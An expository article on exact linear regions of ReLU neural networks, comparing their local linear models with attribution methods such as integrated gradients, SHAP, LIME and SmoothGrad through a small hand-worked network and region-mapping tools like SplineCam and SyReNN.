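# Visual diagnostics for piecewise-linear neural networks, compared with attribution methods

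## Linear regions, attribution scores and model faults

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. Visual diagnostics are plots and tables that show how a trained network turns inputs into outputs and where it goes wrong. These displays can be exact for the large family of networks built from ReLU units, because such a network divides its input space into many small regions and follows a linear formula within each one. Anyone who has the weights can compute the coefficients of these formulas. An analyst can then map the regions, plot the coefficients, or tabulate the number of training examples in each region.

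Attribution methods are the main alternative to visual diagnostics. They give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a borrower's credit score) a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Examples include saliency maps, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP.

### ReLU units and linear regions

A unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result z. When z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The units are arranged in layers, each taking the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs, and a final weighted sum gives the network's output. In a classifier, that output is a score, which another function converts into a probability. The statements about linearity below apply to the score.

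The network is nonlinear only because its hidden units switch on and off. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. When the pattern is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant, so all inputs with the same pattern share one formula. These inputs form a linear region, and the formula's coefficients and intercept make up the region's local linear model.

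These regions have a simple shape. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that each one is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body without dents, and the argument is short. A unit in the first layer switches where its sum equals zero, which is a straight line when there are two inputs and a flat hyperplane when there are more. "On" is one side of it and "off" the other, so each state amounts to one linear inequality. Once the first layer's states are fixed, the sums in the second layer are also linear in the original inputs, and each state there adds another inequality, and so on upwards. A region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, and any overlap of half-spaces is convex: the straight segment between two inputs in the region never leaves it. (Strictly, a polytope is bounded. A region that runs off to infinity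 is a polyhedron, and becomes a polytope once the inputs have limits, as pixel values do.)

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the local linear model in closed form. Number the weight matrices W(0) to W(L) and the bias vectors b(0) to b(L), for a network with L hidden layers. For each hidden layer l, let D(l) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D(l) then does exactly what the ReLU does for that pattern, and the coefficients are

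w = W(L) D(L) W(L−1) D(L−1) … W(1) D(1) W(0)

The intercept collects the biases, each carried forward through the layers above it:

b = b(L) + the sum, for l = 1 to L, of W(L) D(L) … W(l) D(l) b(l−1)

In practice one forward pass gives the pattern for an input, and a handful of matrix products give the formula.

A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take 2ᴺ as an upper limit on the number of regions. Geometry usually keeps the number well below that. A toy network from Sudjianto and colleagues has two inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and four in its second. The first layer cuts the input square into four quadrants. The second layer cuts the quadrant where both first-layer units are on into 11 parts and the two neighbouring quadrants into 5 each. It leaves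 the all-off quadrant whole, because the first layer outputs only zeros there and the second layer's input is therefore constant. The network has 22 regions in total, out of 64 conceivable patterns. For a network with ten hidden units that separates pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags, Chu and colleagues report 78 patterns out of a possible 1,024.

### A network small enough to work by hand

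Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5

Unit h1 switches state along the line x1 + x2 = 1, and h2 along the line x1 = x2. The lines cross at right angles at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges, the most two lines can make.

| Units on | Where | Diagonal of D(1) | f in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | right wedge: x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | 1, 1 | x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5 |
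| h1 only | top wedge: x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 1, 0 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5 |
| h2 only | bottom wedge: x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | 0, 1 | −x1 + x2 + 0.5 |
| neither | left wedge: x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The matrix formula gives the same rows. W(0) has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b(0) is (−1, 0), W(1) is (2, −1) and b(1) is 0.5. With both units on, D(1) changes nothing, so the coefficients are 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (1, 3) and the intercept is 2·(−1) − 1·0 + 0.5 = −1.5. With h2 off, D(1) removes the second row of W(0), so the coefficients are 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2).

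At the input (1, 0.5), both sums equal 0.5, so both units are on and f = 2·0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The region's formula gives the same value, 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. The distance from the input to each unit's switching line is the absolute value of the unit's sum divided by the length of its weight vector. That length is √2 for both units, so each line is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, away. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region is called the region margin. Within this distance of the input, the coefficients (1, 3) hold exactly.

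The region margin can differ from the distance to a different answer. Suppose a positive f means "approve" and a negative f means "refuse". The decision boundary, where f = 0, then follows x1 + 3·x2 = 1.5 in the right wedge and x1 − x2 = 0.5 in the bottom wedge, bending at (0.75, 0.25), where h1 switches. Its nearest point to (1, 0.5) is (0.9, 0.2), about 0.32 away, so the decision changes before the input leaves its region.

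A region map is a drawing of the four wedges with this bent line on top. When the network has more than two inputs, the map shows a two-dimensional slice of the input space. A coefficient plot shows the four pairs of coefficients.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six conflicting definitions of "region" in the literature. Some papers count every activation pattern, even one that occurs only along a line or at a point. Others merge neighbouring sets that have the same formula, and one definition merges such sets even when they do not touch. One network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. The small network above has four regions under all six definitions, but region counts from different papers can be compared only after checking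 what each paper counted.

### Six attribution methods

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the common task of attribution methods as working out how much each input feature contributes to one chosen output, usually the score of one class. For images, the attribution scores form a heatmap, typically with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

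A saliency map shows the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change per tiny change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel, and treats the network as roughly linear around the given image. Its maps plot absolute values, so they don't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

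Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is the amount the feature contributes to the sum.

Integrated gradients measures a prediction against a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiply by the distance each feature travels:

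IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that they call completeness.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages their gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because raw gradient maps look speckled. They got their best pictures with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

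LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's weights. It generates altered versions of the input, such as a text with some words missing, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those predictions, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

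SHAP scores features with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched from "absent" to "present", taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proposed Shapley values as a common measure in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and showed that they are the only scores that add up to the prediction and meet three reasonable conditions. The result assumes a fixed rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule matters.

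Nearly all of these scores depend on the analyst's choice of baseline, noise level, sampling scheme or rule for absent features. Even gradient × input has zero as a built-in reference. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. The coefficients of a local linear model involve no such choice, but they require the weights and describe only one region.

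### Faults that a diagnostic should find

An effect with the wrong sign is the clearest example of a model fault. A lender expects the probability of default to rise as the credit score falls, and Sudjianto and colleagues, two of them at the bank Wells Fargo, write that a regulated lender has to check such effects against business knowledge. A network can get the sign right in most regions and wrong in a few. In the small network, raising x1 raises f in the right wedge and lowers it in the bottom wedge. Whether that is a fault depends on what x1 represents, which no plot shows. A plot can show the sign to someone who knows what x1 represents, but a saliency map of absolute values leaves the sign out.

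Another fault is reliance on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME then showed that its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal the fault because the held-out messages had the same pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis.

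Overfitting, where a network fits accidents of its training examples, differs in that it can already be tested for easily, by comparing accuracy on training data with accuracy on new data. A display is useful here only if it shows more than this comparison does, such as where in the input space the problem lies. Sudjianto and colleagues propose looking for regions that contain a single training example, which they take as a sign of overfitting and instability. Their toolkit, Aletheia, lists such regions.

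Predictions and explanations can both change sharply under small input changes, but in different ways. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so a prediction never literally jumps, though with large coefficients a small step can change it a great deal. The coefficients do jump, at every boundary where the formula changes. In the small network, the inputs (0.76, 0.25) and (0.74, 0.25) both give f = 0.01, yet the coefficient of x1 is +1 at the first and −1 at the second. Smilkov and colleagues saw something similar at scale when they moved an image along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the path, while the classification stayed correct.

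Such a jump reflects the network itself, but others come from the explanation method. LIME fits its linear model to a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in this process. An analyst who sees different explanations for similar inputs has to find out whether the jump comes from the network or the method before blaming the model.

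Finally, the decision boundary may be in the wrong place. Montúfar and colleagues compare two classifiers with 20 hidden units each, one with all of them in a single layer and one with two layers of ten. The deeper network follows the desired boundary more closely, and their figure marks the points that the single-layer network misclassifies. With two inputs, a misplaced boundary is easy to see on a region map. The home-lending model that Sudjianto and colleagues examine has 55 predictors, so a drawing can show only a slice of the input space, and it matters a good deal which slice the software draws.

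### Evidence that a plot helps

An exact plot may not be useful, and a good-looking plot may be neither exact nor useful. Sundararajan and colleagues note that attribution methods are hard to judge because, when a result looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the network or the method is at fault. They found the obvious tests ambiguous. One test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but sometimes the surroundings also contribute to the score.

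Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they looked at 200 images and judged whether the highlights lay on the object. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The two can differ in the cases that matter. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and a reader judging plausibility will mark it down.

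Exact local coefficients solve half of this problem. Inside its region, the local linear model computes the same function as the network, so a strange coefficient comes from the network and is not an artefact of the method. It remains an open question whether a person would notice that coefficient among thousands, and whether it affects any prediction that matters. Neither can be determined from theorems about regions.

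The most convincing evidence would therefore come from an experiment that compares a network with a fault, confirmed without using the plot, to a comparable network without it. Readers or a fixed rule should judge each network without information about which one has the fault. The experiment should count false alarms as well as hits, because a display that makes every network look suspicious will catch every fault. It should also compare the plot with attribution methods and with plain accuracy on well-chosen test data, which takes almost no effort to measure.

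Very little research meets that standard in full, so most of the evidence is partial. A mathematical result can establish that a method is faithful, but not that it is useful. Demonstrations by a tool's developers show that a plot can display a fault, usually in an example the developers picked, but not how often it would miss one. Measured comparisons assess the accuracy and stability of an explanation, which bear only indirectly on the search for faults. A region statistic that correlates with failures across many networks may be good for screening, though network size or training length could explain both. Tests with planted faults have the great advantage of a known answer, but planted faults may be cruder than accidental ones. Studies with people come closest to the real question, provided that the participants and tasks resemble those in actual use.

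Repairing the model also tests a plot, because if the plot has identified the cause of a problem, removing that cause should improve the model on new data. In the newsgroup example, the obvious repair is to remove the message headers, where words like "Posting" come from, but Ribeiro and colleagues report that the classifier then uses the names of prolific posters instead.

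## How attribution scores relate to the exact local coefficients

For a ReLU network, all six attribution methods can be written in terms of the local linear models, but they differ in which regions they use and how they weight them. A raw saliency map uses a single region, while integrated gradients uses every region on a straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP can use regions that this line does not cross, and SmoothGrad and LIME use a neighbourhood of the input. Most of these relations are exact, and they can be checked by hand on the small two-input network. At the input (1, 0.5), both hidden units are on, the output is 1.0, and the local formula is x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5.

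### One region: saliency maps and gradient × input

Inside a region the network computes w·x + b, whose gradient is w. The gradient at (1, 0.5) is therefore (1, 3), the region's coefficients. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) states that, for networks with several outputs, the region's weight matrix is likewise the network's Jacobian, the table of all its partial derivatives, with one row for each output. A raw saliency map therefore shows the coefficients of one local linear model as pixels.

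Only signed gradients of the class score match the exact local coefficients. The original saliency maps drop the signs. The gradient of a softmax probability mixes the coefficients of all the classes, because the probability depends on all their scores. The gradient does not exist on a boundary between regions, where software usually returns the gradient from one side.

A picture of the exact local coefficients can still be hard to interpret. Sattelberg and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and drew the gradient of each of the ten outputs for one image of a 4. In the simplest network, which had a single layer of 128 hidden units, the pictures resembled an ideal shape for each digit. Those from ResNet-152, a very deep network, were harder to interpret, although that network was more accurate (98.9 per cent against 96.0). A saliency map for one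 image also describes a formula that the network applies to almost no other image in the dataset, because even in the simplest network nearly every MNIST image had its own linear region.

For the small network, gradient × input gives 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for x2. The scores add up to 2.5, but the output is 1.0. The remaining −1.5 is the intercept, which isn't tied to any input feature.

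### FullGrad and the missing intercept

The intercept, which comes from the network's biases, can be large in a deep network and changes from region to region. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an image classifier that reached more than 30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when it used only the bias term.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, put this term back. They start with a ReLU network that has no biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every unit's sum, switches no unit, and so doubles the output. It follows that the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input, with nothing left over. To extend the result to ordinary networks, they treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. The output then splits into two sums:

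f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient × input. The terms of the second, called bias-gradients, divide the intercept among the individual biases. In the small network, h1 has a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so its term is −2. The term for h2 is 0 because its bias is zero, and the term for the output bias is 0.5. Adding these to the gradient × input terms gives the output, 1 + 1.5 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.0. Like the coefficients, the bias-gradients are constant throughout a region.

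The decomposition is exact, but attributing output to a bias doesn't always tell a reader much. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and their decomposition assigns the whole output of 1 to the leading constant. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns that output to x. The zero gradient is more useful for judging whether a slightly larger x would change the output, but it doesn't help explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

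Srinivas and Fleuret turn this decomposition into a heatmap called FullGrad, which is only approximate. For each channel of each convolutional layer, they take absolute values, rescale them to between 0 and 1, enlarge the result to the image size, and add everything together. They omit the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image, and after these steps the sum no longer equals the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* makes the same criticism and adds that nobody knew how to adapt the method to tabular data or text. The underlying equation applies to tabular networks, but its bias terms belong to hidden units, not table columns.

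Srinivas and Fleuret tested the FullGrad heatmap in two ways. They blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the network's output changed less with FullGrad's scores than with those of four other methods. On CIFAR-100, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the classifier, and accuracy fell the most with FullGrad's scores. These results depend on the processing steps. The standard version did poorly on a task that turned an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, where the sign of the evidence matters. A version that only enlarged the maps did much better on that task but worse on the two main tests. The heatmap therefore depends on a choice of processing steps as well as on the exact equation.

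### Integrated gradients as an average over regions

The line from the baseline to the input crosses a series of regions, and the coefficients are constant in each. The integral therefore becomes an ordinary weighted average. If λᵣ is the share of the line's length that lies in region r, and wᵢ(r) is the coefficient of feature i there, then

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σᵣ λᵣ · wᵢ(r)

The line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) first runs through the bottom wedge, where only h2 is on and the coefficients are (−1, 1). Unit h1 switches on two-thirds of the way along, at (2/3, 1/3), and the last third of the line lies in the right wedge, where the coefficients are (1, 3). The average coefficient of x1 is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, and that of x2 is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(3) = 5/3. Multiplying these by the changes in x1 and x2, which are 1 and 0.5, gives scores of −1/3 and 5/6. The scores add up to 0.5, the difference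 between the output of 1.0 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline. A single pair of scores cannot show that the output first falls to 1/6 and then rises.

If the baseline lies in the same region as the input, the whole line between them does too, because regions are convex. Integrated gradients then reduces to the local coefficients times the difference between the input and the baseline.

In every other case, the scores depend on how the line is divided, and they can change while the local coefficients stay the same. The input (2, 1) lies further out along the same line, in the same right wedge. Its coefficients are still (1, 3), but only a third of the line to it lies in the bottom wedge, so the score of x1 is now +2/3. In an artificial example from Srinivas and Fleuret, three inputs share the coefficients (3, 1), but integrated gradients ranks x1 above x2 at one input, below x2 at another,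 and level with x2 at the third. They also prove that the underlying conflict is general.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a score. The small network outputs 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the output rises by 0.5 from either baseline to (1, 0.5). The line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) stays in the right wedge, and x1 gets a score of +0.5 while x2 gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but these two baselines can't be distinguished by their output alone.

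### Integrated gradients without sampling error

Software normally estimates the integral by computing gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated it exactly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the line passes from one linear piece of the network to the next.

The algorithm works layer by layer. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are weighted sums, so they change at a constant rate along the line. If a unit's sum is q at the start and r at the end, it reaches zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way. The algorithm cuts the line at each such fraction between 0 and 1. The first layer is linear within each piece, so the algorithm can repeat the step for the next layer. In the small network, the sum for h1 goes from −1 to 0.5, so the cut falls at 1/1.5 = 2/3. The sum for h2 starts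 at zero and then stays positive, so it adds no cut. To get the exact scores, the algorithm takes the gradient at the middle of each piece, multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's change across the piece, and adds the products over all pieces.

Restricting the analysis to a line keeps the computation manageable. For l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces is at most on the order of dˡ, whereas analyses of the full input space can take time exponential in d. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Once the pieces are found, the exact scores also require a gradient for each one. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur later built the algorithm into a tool that also handles two-dimensional slices.

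Exact scores let Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the error in the usual estimate for the first time. They tested three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using every image in the test set and a black baseline. For each image they followed the recommended practice of adding sample points until the scores roughly summed to the change in output. The estimated scores were still off by an average of 25, 24 and 45 per cent for the three networks. Scores can evidently add up to the right total when many of them are wrong, because errors in individual pixels can cancel.

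They then counted how many sample points each network needed to come within 5 per cent of the exact scores, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000.

| Network | Gradients for the exact result | Points needed, usual sum | Points needed, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The usual sum takes the gradient at the start of each step, while the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at its two ends. The trapezoidal rule needed fewer points on average, but in every network it was less accurate than the usual sum for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases where five points happened to give an accurate result while four or six gave a poor one. The same thing occurs in the small network. Cutting the line into three equal steps and taking the gradient in the middle of each happens to give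 exact scores, but two steps give x1 a score of 0, and four give it −1/2.

Most users can fix this with little computation by calculating exact scores for a sample of images, finding how many points the estimate needs, and using that many from then on. The counts of exact gradients also show that the straight line from a black image to a photograph crosses thousands of these networks' linear regions on average. The local linear model at the photograph applies only in the last region, so its influence on the integrated gradients depends on how much of the line that region covers, which will usually be very little.

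The exact method applies to a piecewise-linear output such as a class score. If a softmax is applied to that output, the gradient varies within each piece, so multiplying a single gradient by the width of the piece is no longer exact.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also score each feature, but they pass the output back through the network using their own rules instead of the gradient. LRP starts with the output value and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to the weighted sum. Its most common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator of these proportions to avoid dividing by zero. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between each unit's value and its value at a baseline.

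*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that ε-LRP equals gradient × input if ReLU is the only nonlinearity and ε is negligible. This holds even if the network has biases, which absorb part of the output as it passes back. In the small network, ε-LRP gives 1 and 1.5, the same scores as gradient × input, and the biases absorb the remaining −1.5.

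DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals ε-LRP if the network has no additive biases and every nonlinearity outputs 0 at 0, as ReLU does. Gradient × input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT therefore give identical scores in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives these scores, because without biases no unit changes between active and inactive along the straight line from zero to the input. Most practical networks have biases, so this agreement is a special case.

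The small network has a bias, the −1 in h1, so DeepLIFT differs from gradient × input. Between the baseline and the input, the sum for h1 rises by 1.5 and the unit's output by 0.5, so DeepLIFT uses the ratio 1/3 where the gradient uses 1. For h2 the ratio is 1. The resulting scores are −1/3 and 5/6, the same as those of integrated gradients. The two methods always agree when there is one hidden layer, because each ratio is then the unit's average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, which generally gives a different result from averaging the product of the slopes, as integrated gradients does. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* nevertheless reports a high correlation between the two methods in its tests, except in recurrent networks that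 multiply the outputs of units together.

### Shapley values and the corners of the box

For Shapley values, an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0. The four outputs are then: 0.5 at (0, 0), −0.5 at (1, 0), 0.5 at (0, 0.5) and 1.0 at (1, 0.5). Raising x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by −1 if x2 is absent and by +0.5 if x2 is present, so the score for x1 is the average, −1/4. The corresponding changes for x2 are 0 and +1.5, so its score is 3/4. The two scores sum to 0.5, as the integrated gradients scores do.

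Shapley values are also averages of local coefficients. Sundararajan and colleagues describe them as the result of replacing the straight line from baseline to input with paths that change one feature at a time, and averaging over every order. The small network has two such paths, which run along the edges of the box between baseline and input. The path that changes x2 first passes through the left wedge, where both units are off and all coefficients are zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree because the straight line never enters that wedge.

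The disagreement can be larger. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on min(x1, x2), which a ReLU network can compute, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to x1, which matches the local coefficients of (1, 0), while Shapley values split it equally between x1 and x2. They concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. Their practical objections to Shapley values are stronger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in too many orders to enumerate. Shapley values also evaluate the network at the corners of the box between the baseline and the image, and these mixtures of the two may resemble nothing in the training data.

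Faster methods approximate Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes one of them, DeepSHAP, as exact for combinations of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT's rule, and the small network is such a combination, but the rule gives −1/3 and 5/6 for it instead of the Shapley values −1/4 and 3/4.

### Neighbourhoods: SmoothGrad and LIME

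SmoothGrad averages the coefficients of the surrounding regions, weighting each region by how often a noisy copy of the input lands in it. Suppose the noise at (1, 0.5) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature. Each hidden unit then stays on in 76 per cent of copies, and with enough copies the average is (0.76, 2.28). With a standard deviation of 0.1, hardly any copies leave the region and the result is practically (1, 3). Both units are equally far from switching here, so noise shrinks the two coefficients by the same factor. In other cases, noise can also change their ratio or signs.

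If all of LIME's altered inputs lie in one region, an unrestricted linear fit to the network's outputs recovers the local linear model exactly. They usually don't, because removing a word or a patch of an image is a large change. The fit then spans several regions and may not match the local linear model in any of them.

In the small network, removing features produces the same four points as the Shapley calculation. No linear model passes through all of them, so the best fit depends on how they are weighted. If all four points count equally, the scores for x1 and x2 are −1/4 and 3/4. If each removed feature halves a point's weight, so that points near the original count for more, the scores are 0 and 1. Sampling only within the region gives 1 and 3. The score of x1 can therefore be negative, zero or positive for the same network. With only two features, equal weights reproduce the Shapley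 values. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also uses linear regression, has weights that reproduce them for any number of features.

### Why x1 changes sign

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local coefficients (raw gradient) | 1 | 3 | no fixed meaning |
| Gradient × input, ε-LRP | 1 | 3/2 | output minus intercept, 5/2 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | −1/3 | 5/6 | change from baseline, 1/2 |
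| Shapley values | −1/4 | 3/4 | change from baseline, 1/2 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.28 | no fixed meaning |
| LIME, weight halved per removed feature | 0 | 1 | no fixed meaning |

All of these numbers are correct for the same prediction. The coefficient of x1 measures the effect of a small change at the current input. With both units on, raising x1 by 0.01 adds 0.02 through h1 and subtracts 0.01 through h2, so the output rises. Integrated gradients and Shapley values instead account for the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. For the first two-thirds of the line from (0, 0), h1 is off and x1 acts only through h2, which lowers the output, and this outweighs the final third in the integrated gradients score.

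With x2 held at 0.5, reducing x1 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.9, and no reduction in x1 raises it. The −1/3 therefore does not mean that a lower x1 would raise the output. Its minus sign comes entirely from points on the line where x2 is smaller than it is at the input.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the same distinction, between local and global attribution, with a linear model. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, so an extra dollar earns more in the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. The two kinds of score can rank the inputs of a linear model differently, but they always agree in sign when the baseline is zero and the inputs are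 positive. In a ReLU network, their signs can also differ.

The lender expects risk to fall as the credit score rises. A positive coefficient on the credit score means that predicted risk instead rises with the credit score around that applicant, whatever the baseline. A positive integrated-gradients attribution does not establish this. Even if predicted risk never rises with the credit score, the attribution will be positive or zero for any applicant whose credit score is below the baseline, because the method multiplies a negative or zero coefficient by a negative difference.

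## Maps of regions and decision boundaries

A region map shows, on a flat slice of the input space, how far an input's linear region extends, what the network does beyond it, and where the decision changes. The coefficients at that input don't show these things. Several tools compute such maps exactly from the weights. The evidence that the maps reveal faults comes almost entirely from demonstrations, in which researchers map a model and point out something odd.

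### How SplineCam draws a slice

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes all the regions and the decision boundary inside a polygon that the user places in the input space. The polygon lies in a plane, which the user can define with three inputs, such as three photographs. Every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the three inputs, with weights that add up to 1.

The small two-input network is an example, with the unit square as the polygon. SplineCam starts with the first layer, where each unit switches along a straight line. Here those lines are x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2, the diagonals of the square. The program finds where the lines cross each other and the sides of the polygon, sorts the crossing points along each line, and joins neighbouring points. This gives a graph, a set of points connected by edges.

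The program then finds the closed cells in the graph. It starts from an edge on the border of the polygon and searches for the shortest other route between the two ends of that edge. The route and the edge together enclose one cell. The program then repeats the search from each interior edge on the route. An interior edge separates two cells, so the program may use it twice, once in each direction. In the example, the search finds four triangles that meet at (0.5, 0.5).

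The first layer is a single linear function within each cell, so a second-layer unit's switching line is straight inside a cell but has a different equation in each. Suppose the small network had a second-layer unit with the sum h1 + h2 − 0.25. In the right triangle, where h1 and h2 are both on, the sum equals 2·x1 − 1.25, so the unit switches along x1 = 0.625. It switches along x1 + x2 = 1.25 in the top triangle and along x1 − x2 = 0.25 in the bottom triangle. In the left triangle the sum is always −0.25, so the unit never switches. The three pieces form one line with two bends, which cuts three of the four triangles in two and leaves seven regions. SplineCam repeats the search for cells inside each triangle and then moves on to the next layer.

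SplineCam computes the decision boundary last, treating the output as one more unit. For each cell, it finds the line where that cell's formula for the output equals zero, and keeps only the part of the line inside the cell. In the original small network, the formula for the top triangle is zero along x1 + x2 = 0.75. That line lies outside the triangle, so SplineCam discards it. The segments in the bottom and right triangles join to form the bent boundary worked out earlier.

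### What a map costs

In a plane, n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 cells, so the work for a single layer grows with the square of its width. SplineCam's largest single-layer example has 1,000 units, so the maximum is 500,501 cells. SplineCam found 132,569, because many of the lines miss the chosen square or cross each other outside it.

SyReNN, the tool by Sotoudeh and colleagues, produces the same kind of map with a different method. It starts with a polygon and cuts it in two along a switching line that has corners on both sides. It repeats this on the pieces until no switching line separates the corners of any piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Sotoudeh and colleagues did not encounter this in practice.

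| Tool | Network | Regions in the slice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplineCam | one hidden layer of 1,000 units, untrained | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| SplineCam | convolutional classifier for two kinds of cat | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| SplineCam | VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes |
| SyReNN | aircraft-avoidance network with 300 units | 30,769 to 38,965 | about 0.1 seconds |
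| SyReNN | digit classifier with 3,000 units | 665,990 | 78 seconds, or 4 with a graphics card |

The times come from different machines and slices, so they can't be used to rank the tools, but they do show that a small network takes almost no time to map. Mapping about a thousand regions of VGG16 took seven minutes, while the much smaller cat classifier had up to 120 times as many regions in one slice.

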